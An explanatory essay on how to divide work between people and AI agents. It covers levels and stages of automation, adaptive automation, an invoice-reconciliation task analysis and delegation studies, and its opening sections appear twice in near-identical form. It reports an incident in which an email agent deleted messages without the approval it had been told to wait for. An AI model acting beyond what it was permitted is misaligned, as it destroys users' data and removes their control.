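# Choosing which subtasks to hand to AI agents and when to hand them back

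## Function allocation and partial delegation to AI agents

Function allocation is the division of a job between people and machines. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, have examined it since the 1950s, mostly in cockpits, control rooms and vehicles. It now applies to office work too, because workers can give part of a job to an AI agent. An agent is a system built on a language model that takes a goal, chooses its own steps and acts through software tools such as email or a calendar.

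In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta (alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend), had an AI agent go through her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program running on a Mac mini. She told it "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent started deleting emails without her approval. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and shut it down there.

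Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026) reports that the entire inbox was lost and TechBriefly that more than 200 emails were, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempted deletion. Yue blamed a step called context compaction. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, and when a session exceeds that limit, the agent's software replaces the earlier part with a shorter version. Here, the shorter version left out the instruction to wait for approval. In a reply that Futurism's *Safety Last* reproduces, Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake" and attributed it to overconfidence after weeks of success with the test inbox.

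Anyone who delegates part of a job to an agent has to decide which parts to hand over and when to change that division once the work is under way. Yue had divided the work with some care, so that the agent would read and propose and she would decide, but she had no quick way to take the work back.

### The basic terms

A function is something that has to happen for a system to reach its goal, such as keeping an aircraft on course or keeping an inbox in order. O'Hara and Higgins (2020) note in *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that designers can break a function down into tasks and assign either the whole function or the separate tasks. The useful unit for delegation to an agent is the subtask, a part of a job that has its own input, output and test of success and is small enough to give to one party. "List the newsletters I have not opened since June"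 is a subtask. The mailbox is the input, the list is the output, and anyone can check the list against the mailbox. Voloshin (2026), in *Stop treating AI agents like mind readers*, cites "Improve our marketing" as typical of the commands that businesses now give their agents. This is not a subtask, because it includes no test of when the work is done.

Static allocation assigns each function permanently, while dynamic allocation lets the assignment change during the work. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, illustrates the difference with two functions on an airliner, steering it left and right along its route and controlling its climb and descent. Pilots usually do both at takeoff. During the climb they may keep the steering and leave the vertical path to the automation. In cruise they often hand over both, and during descent they may take one back. With static allocation, a designer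 would have to automate neither function, one, the other, or both for the whole of every flight, and none of these options is practical.

Handing over a subtask means passing it from a person to an agent, and handing it back means returning it to the person, regardless of who starts the return. A trigger is a condition that sets off either change. Inagaki calls this back-and-forth trading of control. He distinguishes it from sharing, in which a person and a machine work on one function at the same time, as a driver and power steering do.

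Workload and situation awareness describe the state of the person. Workload is the share of someone's limited mental capacity that the work demands at a given time. Situation awareness means perceiving what is going on in a task, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. Delegation can reduce workload but also weaken situation awareness. For example, someone whose agent answers the routine mail has less to do, but may no longer know what the firm has promised its customers this week.

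### Stages and levels of automation

The word "automated" is too coarse to describe most divisions of work between people and machines, so researchers have long used scales instead. The best known comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated underwater machines. The table gives a simplified version of the scale's ten levels.

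| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does the whole task |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts without asking, and always reports afterwards |
| 8 | Acts without asking, and reports if the person asks |
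| 9 | Acts without asking, and reports only if its own rules call for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, whatever the person wants |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters in practice because the agent no longer waits for a person's approval. If the person is at lunch and doesn't veto an action in time, the agent carries it out.

One number for a whole system still hides a good deal, since a machine may do nearly all of one part of the work and none of another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the work into four stages and gave each stage its own level, from low to high:

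- Acquiring information. A radar does this, and so does a program that collects every message mentioning a given client.
- Analysing it. A laptop that works out how long its battery will last has automated this stage.
- Deciding what to do. The collision warning system on an airliner selects a manoeuvre and calls out "climb", which puts it at level 4, because the pilots can disregard the advice.
- Acting. A photocopier that sorts and staples has automated more of this stage than one that leaves a loose pile.

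A single system can have high automation at some stages and low automation at others. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, give the example of THAAD, an American missile defence system. Its first three stages have fairly high automation and its last has low automation, so that a person keeps control of the firing.

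Christopher Wickens, in his part of Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, defines the degree of automation by both the level of machine authority and how far the automation extends into the later stages. The degree rises when the machine needs less approval and when it goes on from gathering information to choosing and acting. This gives a rough ordering rather than a measurement. One system clearly has a higher degree than another if it is at least as automated at every stage and more automated at one of them. The definition does not determine whether an agent that reads a whole mailbox but only makes recommendations ranks above or below a simple filter that checks only the sender's address and deletes messages on its own.

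Yue's inbox shows the model at work on an office task.

| Stage | Work in the inbox | Division Yue asked for | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Reading the messages | Agent (high) | Agent (high) |
| Analysing it | Working out which ones still matter | Agent (high) | Agent (high) |
| Deciding | Choosing what to delete | Agent recommends, Yue chooses (level 4) | Agent chooses (level 7 or above) |
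| Acting | Deleting | Agent, after approval (level 5) | Agent, without approval (level 7 or above) |

Nothing changed in the first two rows. In the last two, the degree of automation rose partway through the job without anyone deciding to raise it.

The stages matter because an error does more harm at some than at others. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe a 2007 experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which participants in a simulated battle had to pick the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it. Some had an aid that listed the possible pairings with facts such as distances and left the choice to them. Others had an aid that ranked all the pairings, offered the top three or named the best. These three kinds of aid were right either 80 or 60 percent of the time. They improved decisions more than the plain list did when they were right, but accuracy fell sharply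 with all three when they were wrong, which did not happen with the list. The drop was larger when the aid was right 80 percent of the time than when it was right 60 percent of the time, presumably because people had more reason to stop checking it.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo conclude from results like these that designers can automate the first two stages heavily, but should automate decisions only moderately unless the machine is perfectly reliable. This is a sensible default, though other readers and I would find exceptions.

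## Function allocation and partial delegation to AI agents

Function allocation is the division of a job between people and machines. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, have examined it since the 1950s, mostly in cockpits, control rooms and vehicles. It has recently become relevant to office work too, because workers can now give part of a desk job to an AI agent. An agent is a system built on a language model. It takes a goal, chooses its own steps and acts through software tools such as an email account or a calendar.

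In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs work at Meta on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), delegated part of her email sorting to an AI agent. She asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on a Mac mini, to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). This arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent started deleting emails without her approval. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and shut it down there.

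Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026) reports the loss of the entire inbox and TechBriefly the loss of more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete. Yue attributed the failure to context compaction. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session exceeds that limit, the agent's software replaces the earlier part with a shorter version. By Yue's account, the shorter version omitted the instruction to wait for approval. In a reply reproduced in Futurism's *Safety Last*, Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake" and blamed overconfidence after weeks of success with the test inbox.

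Anyone who delegates part of a job to an agent has to decide which parts to hand over and when to change that division during the work. Yue had divided the work with some care, so that the agent would read and propose and she would decide, but she had no quick way to take the work back.

### The basic terms

A function is something that has to happen for a system to reach its goal, such as keeping an aircraft on course or keeping an inbox in order. O'Hara and Higgins (2020) note in *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that designers can break a function down into tasks and assign either the whole function or the separate tasks. The useful unit for delegation to an agent is the subtask, a part of a job that has its own input, output and test of success and is small enough to give to one party. "List the newsletters I have not opened since June" is a subtask.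 The mailbox is the input, the list is the output, and anyone can check the list against the mailbox. Voloshin (2026), in *Stop treating AI agents like mind readers*, gives "Improve our marketing" as an example of the commands businesses now issue to agents. This is not a subtask, because neither party can tell from it when the work is done.

Function allocation is static if each function stays with whoever first received it, and dynamic if the division changes during the work. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003), a handbook chapter, illustrates the difference with two functions on an airliner, steering left and right along the route and controlling climb and descent. Pilots usually do both at takeoff. During the climb they may keep the steering and leave the vertical path to the automation, in cruise they often hand over both, and during the descent they may take one back. A static design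 would have to automate neither function, only one, only the other, or both for the whole of every flight, and none of these options is practical.

Handing over a subtask means passing it from a person to an agent, and handing it back means returning it to the person, no matter who starts the return. A trigger is a condition that causes a change in either direction. Human factors researchers call this exchange "trading" control. They distinguish it from "sharing" control, in which a person and a machine work on the same function at the same time, as a driver and power steering do.

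Workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that their work takes up at a given time. Situation awareness means perceiving what is going on in a task, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. An agent can change both at once. For example, someone whose agent answers the routine mail has less to do but may no longer know what the firm has promised its customers this week.

### Stages and levels of automation

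The word "automated" is usually too coarse to describe how work is divided between people and machines, and researchers have long used scales instead. The best known is from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated underwater machines. The scale has ten levels, which the table simplifies.

| Level | What the computer does |
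|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does the whole task |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts without asking, and always reports afterwards |
| 8 | Acts without asking, and reports if the person asks |
| 9 | Acts without asking, and reports only if its own rules call for it |
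| 10 | Decides and acts alone, whatever the person wants |

At level 5, the agent waits for a person's approval before it acts. Moving to level 6 lets it act unless the person vetoes the action in time, so it can go ahead while the person is away.

One number for a whole system still hides a good deal, since a machine may do nearly all of one part of the work and none of another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the work into four stages and gave each stage its own level, from low to high:

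- Acquiring information. A radar does this, and so does a program that collects every message mentioning a given client.
- Analysing it. A laptop that works out how long its battery will last automates this stage.
- Deciding what to do. The collision avoidance system on an airliner selects a manoeuvre and calls out "climb". Inagaki puts it at level 4, because pilots who are sure the advice is wrong may disregard it.
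- Acting. A photocopier that sorts and staples automates more of this stage than one that leaves a loose pile.

A single system can have high automation at some stages and low automation at others. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) gives the example of THAAD, an American missile defence system. It has fairly high automation of the first three stages and low automation of the last, which leaves a person in control of carrying out the action.

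Christopher Wickens, in his part of Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, defines degree of automation by combining level, which is how much authority the machine has, with stage, which is how far the automation extends from gathering information to choosing and acting. The degree rises when the machine needs less approval or takes on later stages. This gives a rough ordering, not a measurement. One system has a higher degree than another if it is at least as automated at every stage and more automated at one of them. The definition does not settle how to rank an agent that reads a whole mailbox and only makes recommendations against a filter that checks just the sender's address and deletes messages on its own.

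Sorting an inbox is a convenient office task to classify, because Yue's instruction fixed a level for each stage.

| Stage | Work in the inbox | Division Yue asked for | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Reading the messages | Agent (high) | Agent (high) |
| Analysing it | Working out which ones still matter | Agent (high) | Agent (high) |
| Deciding | Choosing what to delete | Agent recommends, Yue chooses (level 4) | Agent chooses (level 7 or above) |
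| Acting | Deleting | Agent, after approval (level 5) | Agent, without approval (level 7 or above) |

Nothing changed in the first two rows. In the last two, the degree of automation rose partway through the job, although nobody had decided to raise it.

The stages matter because errors do more harm at some than at others. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe a 2007 experiment by Rovira and colleagues, in which participants in a simulated battle had to pick the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it. One aid listed the possible pairings with facts such as distances and left the choice to the participant. Three others gave advice by ranking all the pairings, offering the top three or naming the best. The advice was right either 80 or 60 percent of the time. All three advising aids improved decisions more than the plain list when they were right, but when they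 were wrong, accuracy fell sharply, which did not happen with the list. The drop was larger at 80 percent reliability than at 60. People had grown used to good advice and followed the bad advice too. This is close to what researchers call complacency, which means checking an automated task less than its real failure rate warrants.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo conclude that designers can automate the first two stages heavily but should automate decisions only moderately unless the machine is perfectly reliable. This is a reasonable default, but it has exceptions. Inagaki cites the Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilots applied full thrust immediately after a ground warning but did not retract the speed brake they had extended for the descent. A mechanism that retracted it without waiting for the pilots' approval could have prevented the crash, and it is hard to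 think of a situation in which a pilot would want full thrust and the speed brake together.

### From Fitts's list to general-purpose agents

Research on function allocation goes back to a 1951 report edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts, which listed what people do better and what machines do better. Automation in those years mostly took over physical work. Computers later made it possible to automate decisions too, and Sheridan and Verplank's report described the job this left to people as supervisory control, in which a person runs a physical process through a computer. Someone who watches an AI agent work through a mailbox has much the same job, although no physical process is involved.

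The idea of changing how tasks are divided between human and computer during the work came out of a project on artificial intelligence in the cockpit, which the US Air Force sponsored at the University of Illinois in 1974. According to Inagaki's history, the investigators were at first busy getting the technology to work. Then they found situations in which the pilot and the computer chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action. Listing each party's strengths didn't help, because either could often do the task well enough. William Rouse, whose work on the project made the idea known, later recalled the question that followed: "Why should function, tasks, etc. be strictly allocated to only one performer?"

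Rouse proposed adaptive aiding, computer help that varies with the situation. *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*, a NASA report (Prinzel, 2003), quotes the conditions he set for it in 1988. The amount of help should increase when the person's performance would otherwise drop below an acceptable level. The aid should become simpler to use as the work gets harder. The aid will probably have to start any change in the amount of help, because by then the person will be too busy to ask. Not everyone accepted that last condition, and researchers now distinguish adaptive automation, in which the system starts the change, from adaptable automation, in which the person does.

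Adaptive automation was mostly theory for some years. A US Navy programme on intelligent cockpits then funded experiments, and those from the 1990s found that adaptive automation could at least partly even out workload and reduce complacency. The US Army tried a related system in its Apache helicopters, which let pilots negotiate with the automation over who did which flight task. O'Hara and Higgins reviewed the field in 2020 and found that adaptive automation generally improved both task performance and people's understanding of the automation. They found favourable but limited evidence that it also helps people notice a failure and recover from it.

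The machines in these studies did a few tasks in one kind of workplace, and a designer had chosen those tasks well in advance. A general-purpose agent has no such fixed set of tasks. According to OpenClaw's website, quoted by Ahmed (2026) in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, the agent can clear an inbox, send emails, manage a calendar and check the user in for flights. It will also attempt almost any other desk work. Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), who work at the US nuclear regulator, note in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* that such systems now match or beat people at some tasks that once seemed to need a human. They suggest that allocation may have to depend more on context and move along a continuum, whereas older methods chose between person and machine.

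With AI agents, the decision about which functions to delegate also falls to the user. In a cockpit, engineers decide which functions the automation can take and build the limits into the equipment. Yue made the same kind of decision by typing one sentence, and only that sentence kept the agent at level 5.

### The promise of dynamic allocation

Changing the division of work during a task is supposed to keep the benefits of automation while reducing the drawbacks of a fixed division. Wickens summarises the conventional view of those drawbacks: a higher degree of automation improves routine performance and lowers workload, but it also lowers situation awareness, and people cope worse when the automation fails. People can also lose skills they don't use, which is known as skill decay. In Prinzel's account of dynamic allocation, the pilot gets help from automation only when the task demands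 more than they can handle, and otherwise flies by hand, which keeps them involved.

Applied to desk work, this is a testable hypothesis. If it is correct, a worker who hands subtasks to an agent in busy periods and takes them back in quiet ones will have a lower peak workload than a colleague who keeps everything. The worker will also notice the agent's mistakes sooner, and be better able to do the job without it, than a colleague who hands over the same subtasks permanently.

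Fixed automation may do less harm than is usually thought. Wickens and four co-authors reported in 2010 that a higher degree of automation did not necessarily make people worse at handling failures, and good displays and training may account for some of the difference. Switching also has drawbacks. Critics warned as early as 1994 that a system becomes harder to predict when it keeps changing what it does, and Glenn Wilson, another contributor to Hancock and colleagues, notes that help at the wrong moment interferes with the person and adds to their workload.

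Work can also come back at a busy time. Inagaki describes a crew who have set up an automatic landing when the controller tells them that strong winds have ruled out that approach. The other runway has no equipment for automatic landings, and the approach to it crosses mountains. The pilots have to switch off the autopilot and fly the approach by hand, under time pressure, just when they could most use the help.

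## Splitting a job and judging which parts suit an agent

At the end of each month, a company's accounts clerk reconciles suppliers' invoices, checking them against what the company ordered and received. Suppose an invoice charges £1,680 for 120 boxes of paper at £14 each, but the warehouse's delivery note shows only 100 boxes. The clerk has to find out what happened to the other 20, get a decision on whether the company owes the £280 for them, record the right amount in the accounts and tell the supplier. An agent could do some of this work, and the company has to decide which parts.

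### Breaking the job into subtasks

Human factors researchers often divide a job by hierarchical task analysis. The analyst starts with the goal of the whole job, splits it into smaller goals and splits those again, noting at each step the order of the parts and what sets each one off. The goal here is a set of accounts that shows what the company really owes each supplier. Six subtasks lead to it:

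1. Collect documents: gather the order, the delivery note and the invoice for each purchase.
2. Match lines: compare every line of the invoice with the other two documents.
3. Investigate mismatches: find out why a quantity or price differs.
4. Decide disputed amounts: settle what the company will pay.
5. Post entries: record the agreed amounts in the accounts.
6. Write to suppliers: ask about a difference, or tell them what the company has decided.

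The order of the steps varies. An invoice that matches goes straight to posting, while a mismatch may require two letters to the supplier, one to ask what happened and one to give the decision.

An analyst could keep splitting the job, since matching a line means finding the product on the order and comparing the quantity and price. But for delegation, they can stop once each piece meets the definition of a subtask. It also helps to split the job where the requirements change. Investigating a mismatch requires facts and deciding what to pay requires authority, so these are separate subtasks even if the clerk does both in one phone call.

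An agent can also split the job. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Human Tool*, built one that broke a job into pieces, decided which to do itself and which to bring to the person, and stayed in charge of the whole job. It called on the person when it lacked a capability (such as creative judgement), or when it needed information only the person had or authority only the person could give. In a test, 32 people planned trips or outlined stories. They performed better with this agent than with an ordinary assistant they directed, and they also found the work less demanding on the kind of task that AI does well. The sessions lasted 15 minutes and nobody's money was at stake, so this is weak evidence for letting an agent run an accounts job. The three reasons for calling on a person are useful whether the agent or the person is in charge.

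### Three traditional rules for assigning subtasks

Inagaki, following William Rouse's classification, describes three traditional rules for dividing work between people and machines. Designers can give each function to whichever does it better, automate everything they can and leave people the rest, or choose the division that costs least.

The best-known guide to who does what better is the list in Fitts's 1951 report. The table puts its eleven statements in simpler words.

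| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding fast and applying great force smoothly |
| Recognising patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and adapting procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
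| Inductive reasoning (drawing general conclusions from particular cases) | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

By this list, the machine should match the invoice lines, because that is routine comparison, and a person should investigate the mismatches. But an agent that reads a supplier's emails and works out that the missing boxes are on back order is reasoning inductively and adapting its procedure. The 1951 report warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) cited machine learning as a form of induction and noted that computers recognised faces better than people in some conditions. Dickerson and colleagues now doubt that the list has any role in allocation decisions.

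The rule behind the list doesn't depend on its eleven entries, but it has its own problems. Inagaki points out that the better party may not always be better, since people tire and work less well under time pressure. He also cites Thomas Sheridan's complaint that a fair comparison needs data on the particular setting, which designers mostly don't have. An accounts department can get some of this data by giving the agent last year's invoices, whose correct treatment the department already knows, and comparing the number of errors the agent makes with the clerk's.

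Even good data on how the person and the agent each perform alone may be misleading, because the two will work together. Tang and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and co-authors, who found that combining people with AI tended to improve results when the people were better on their own, and often worsened results when the AI was better. If the agent matches lines more accurately than the clerk, the clerk could add errors by overruling it on instinct.

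Automating everything possible became the prevailing approach when designers saw people as the weak link in a system, according to O'Hara and Higgins. It leaves people with leftover duties that nobody chose to suit them. In the invoice job, the clerk would get the disputes and the few mismatches the agent could not explain, without having seen the hundreds of ordinary invoices from which a clerk learns what is normal. Inagaki adds that people may not know whether they or the automation are responsible for a function. This approach used to be limited because engineers could not build a machine for most tasks. General-purpose agents make it worse because they will attempt nearly all of them, including those they do badly.

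The cost rule sometimes favours the person, since employing someone can be cheaper than automating. Inagaki objects that the rule, like the policy of automating everything possible, ignores what people are like and whether the remaining job will satisfy them. The rule can also pick the more expensive option if the company counts only the price of running the agent and omits the cost of checking its work and correcting its mistakes.

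### The objection that automation changes the work

A deeper criticism is that all three rules treat a job as a set of fixed pieces that either party could do. Nehemiah Jordan argued in 1963 that people and machines should not be compared in this way. According to de Winter and Dodou, he argued that anyone who describes human work in terms that suit a machine will always be able to imagine a machine that does it better, and will end up trying to "design the man out of the system". Jordan did not dispute the facts in Fitts's list, and Sheridan later proposed keeping them but no longer treating people and machines as competitors, because they complement each other.

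Dekker and Woods (2002) went further in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, arguing that no list of who does what can predict the effects of automation, because automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Their title mocks the nickname of such lists, which *The ironies of human factors* (2025) spells out as "Men Are Better At" and "Machines Are Better At". Instead of asking who does what, they would ask of people and machines, "How do we make them get along together?"

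In the invoice job, a clerk who matches lines by hand reads every invoice and learns in passing that one supplier rounds up its quantities and another raised its prices in March. If the agent takes over the matching, the clerk stops learning these things. The clerk still investigates mismatches, but this is now harder because they have to look up what they used to know. The clerk also has to check the agent's matches, a subtask that was not in the original six.

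De Winter and Dodou defend the list, but as a scientific theory rather than a design method. In their view it explains which functions people have automated, and they judge it by six criteria from cognitive science:

- plausible assumptions
- a reasonable explanation
- clarity
- simplicity
- fit with what people have observed
- application to new cases

They find that it does well on all six, because designers do automate routine work and leave planning and diagnosis to people. More elaborate methods mostly cover narrow cases, and many have only been tried in laboratories. They say theories of human-machine teamwork don't tell a designer whether to automate a given function and are hard to prove wrong. They also show that the 1951 report already warned that pilots could lose skills they seldom used, and that people might struggle to take over from a machine that broke down.

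This defence concedes a lot. A theory of what companies tend to automate isn't a guide to what a manager should automate, and Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that he "fell into the trap of trying to make a list". But de Winter and Dodou are right that the critics' alternative leaves the practical question open, because "get along together" doesn't settle who should match the invoice lines. The criticism is most useful after the subtasks are assigned, when a manager can work out how each one the person keeps has changed.

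### Interdependence

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues developed a way to take this second step. They look at how the parties depend on each other in each subtask, including the ones that only one of them performs. For every subtask, the analyst asks who could do it, who could help, and what each would need from the other. These needs come under three headings:

- Observability. Can each party see what the other is doing and how far it has got?
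- Predictability. Can each party tell what the other will do next?
- Directability. Can each party influence what the other does, and in time?

Summer Yue's arrangement with her inbox agent lacked predictability and directability.

People who delegate to an agent easily forget that the questions apply in both directions. Suppose the clerk agrees on the phone that the supplier will send the 20 missing boxes next week, and notes this on paper, where the agent cannot see it. The agent finds a shortfall and, if it has permission to write to suppliers, complains about boxes the supplier has already agreed to send. Neither the clerk nor the agent did their own subtask badly. The agent had no access to the agreement, so the remedy is a shared log of agreements rather than a better agent.

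Interdependence analysis takes more effort than a list, and it would reveal almost nothing about a subtask such as adding up a column. It also doesn't settle which party should do work that both could do. It is useful for showing what a proposed division will require before anyone adopts it. If the clerk would have to read everything the agent reads to direct it, handing over the subtask saves little.

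### Evidence from air traffic control

In *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages*, Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues (2002) tested whether some kinds of subtask suit adaptive automation better than others. Forty students guided simulated aircraft to an airport while seeing only a small part of the radar screen through a movable "keyhole". They had to find each aircraft, click to open a communication link, wait, and click again to clear it for landing before it reached the airport or collided with another. They also had to watch a gauge and press a key whenever its pointer left the green zone.

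The gauge task measured how much attention the students had to spare. The automation switched on when a student's performance on this task fell well below their own training average, and switched off when performance rose well above that average. The students got no warning of either change.

The automation took a different form in each of four groups, following the four stages described earlier:

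- Gathering information. The computer moved the keyhole and could lock it on to an aircraft.
- Analysis. The computer showed a table of all the aircraft with their speeds, distances and possible collisions, in random order.
- Decision. The computer showed a table that ranked the aircraft by priority, and the students carried out its instructions.
- Action. The students clicked once, and the computer issued the clearance itself.

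A fifth group had no automation.

The students did significantly better on the gauge when the computer gathered information or carried out actions than when it provided analysis. The analysis group did worse with the automation than without it, probably because the table gave them more to look at and think about. The action group also did best at clearing aircraft while the automation was on, although this difference did not reach the usual standard of statistical significance. In the second of two trials, that group outperformed the group without automation while both were working by hand.

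Kaber and colleagues concluded that people adapt better to changes in the automation of simple perceptual and physical work than to changes in the automation of analysis and decisions. O'Hara and Higgins report the same conclusion from *Adaptive Automation of Human-Machine System Information-Processing Functions* (Kaber, Wright and colleagues, 2005), which appears to be the journal version of the same experiment.

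The evidence for decisions is thinner than for analysis. The decision aid did not differ significantly from the information-gathering aid on the gauge, or in how long the automation stayed on. The analysis and decision groups also had six aircraft on the screen, while the other two groups had five. The researchers chose these numbers to even out the workload, but based them on ratings from only four people. Each stage had only one aid, so a badly designed table could explain the result for analysis. Kaber and colleagues cite a 1997 study in which experienced controllers used a program that spotted conflicts between aircraft and suggested solutions. The controllers' workload rose least when the program came on only in heavy traffic, which suggests that turning help with decisions on and off can work.

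The successful aids removed steps, while the analysis aid added something to read. In office work, an agent that fetches the delivery note for the missing boxes saves the clerk a step, but one that writes a page of commentary on every mismatch may leave the clerk with more to do, even if the commentary is correct.

### How people divide coding work with an agent

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers real work on a much larger scale. It analyses about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and credited each one to the user or the agent. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished, while execution decisions included which files to change and what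 code to write.

On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions. This only partly resembles the pattern in the air traffic experiment. Users mostly kept the large decisions, but "execution" here includes many small ones, and the agent made most of those. So the stage of the work is a poor guide to what people will delegate. They readily hand over decisions that fall within a goal they have set.

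The model also rated each user's knowledge of the task's subject, as distinct from their coding skill, on a five-point scale. An accountant who has never programmed but can state exactly which reconciliation rules a program must enforce counts as an expert on that task. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the model judged that the user had achieved their aim and the transcript contained at least one piece of hard evidence, such as a passing test, saved work or the user's confirmation.

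| Outcome | Novices | Users with more expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Gave up with no code written, after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

These figures compare sessions matched on kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad type of occupation. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate. Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for everyone else.

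Experts also got more work out of each instruction. A typical instruction from an expert led the agent to take about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice. This suggests that in the invoice job, the clerk who knows the suppliers should direct the agent, since a temporary worker with the same software would get less from it.

Anthropic sells the tool it studied, and it could not see whether anyone used the results afterwards. The study left out sessions that ran without a person taking part, which make up a substantial share of use. It also rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was what the user asked the agent to verify, and one sign of success was a passing test, so a user who asked for tests could score higher on both. Because the study did not assign users to divide the work in a particular way, the 70 and 20 percent figures only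 describe what users did, and a different split might have worked better.

### What workers want to hand over

People's willingness to delegate depends on more than who would do the work better. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each person rated nine of 45 possible uses of an agent, one from each of nine areas of life. People were more willing to delegate communication and travel than health and professional work. They wanted more automation when they trusted the agent, had used AI for that task before or expected to save money. They wanted less when they thought they would lose the satisfaction of doing the task themselves. Concern about privacy made no difference once the other factors were accounted for.

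In written answers, many respondents favoured letting the agent do much of the work while a person stayed involved or had the last word. Wheeler and colleagues report a similar result from Shao and colleagues (2025), who examined 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Workers in that study most often wanted an equal partnership with the agent, and for nearly half the tasks they wanted more human control than experts thought technically necessary.

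That gap may mean that workers are too cautious, or that they know things about their tasks that the experts don't, such as which suppliers take offence at a blunt letter. The surveys can't settle which is right, because they measure preferences and not results. The 2026 survey also used short imaginary scenarios, and only about 58 people rated each one. Its results are still useful to a manager, since a clerk who loses the part of the job they enjoy may do the rest less well. But the fact that people generally like delegating communication is a poor reason to let an agent write to suppliers, because a letter about a disputed invoice can commit the company to paying.

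### Rating the invoice subtasks

No single rule is enough, but the rules and the evidence together point to five properties of a subtask that a company can judge before handing it over. Testability is how easily someone can tell whether the result is right. Reversibility is how easily someone can undo a mistake. Missing context is what the agent would need to know but can't find in the files it can read. Authority is the right to bind the company, which some subtasks require. Dependence is what a subtask needs from other subtasks and how far its errors spread.

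In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Weiss (2026) argues that delegation suits tasks that are well understood and self-contained, and that people should first work through a task with the AI, prompt by prompt, while the knowledge the task needs is still in their heads. The paper is a set of design recommendations, not an experiment, and assumes the user can judge the output.

The ratings below are judgements for an ordinary company that keeps most of its records on computer.

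| Subtask | Testability | Reversibility | Missing context | Need for authority | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect documents | Medium: a missing document is easy to overlook | High | Low | Low | Needs little; every later subtask relies on it |
| Match lines | High: anyone can repeat the comparison | High | Low | Low | Needs complete documents |
| Investigate mismatches | Medium: a wrong explanation can sound right | High, if the agent only reads | High: phone calls, warehouse habits | Low | Needs correct matches, and sometimes a supplier's reply |
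| Decide disputed amounts | Low: there may be no single right answer | Low once the supplier knows | High: past favours, future orders | High | Needs a sound investigation |
| Post entries | High: the entry must equal the agreed amount | Medium: harder after the month closes or the money goes out | Low | Medium | Needs correct matches and decisions |
| Write to suppliers | Medium: facts are checkable, tone less so | Low once sent | Medium | Medium to high | Needs the investigation, and often the decision |

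Matching lines suits an agent best, and deciding disputed amounts suits it least. Turning the words into numbers and adding them up would be a mistake, because the need for authority is enough on its own to keep disputed amounts with a person. However good the agent's judgement becomes, that remains true until the company delegates the authority. The company could delegate part of it, for instance by letting the agent accept any difference under £5.

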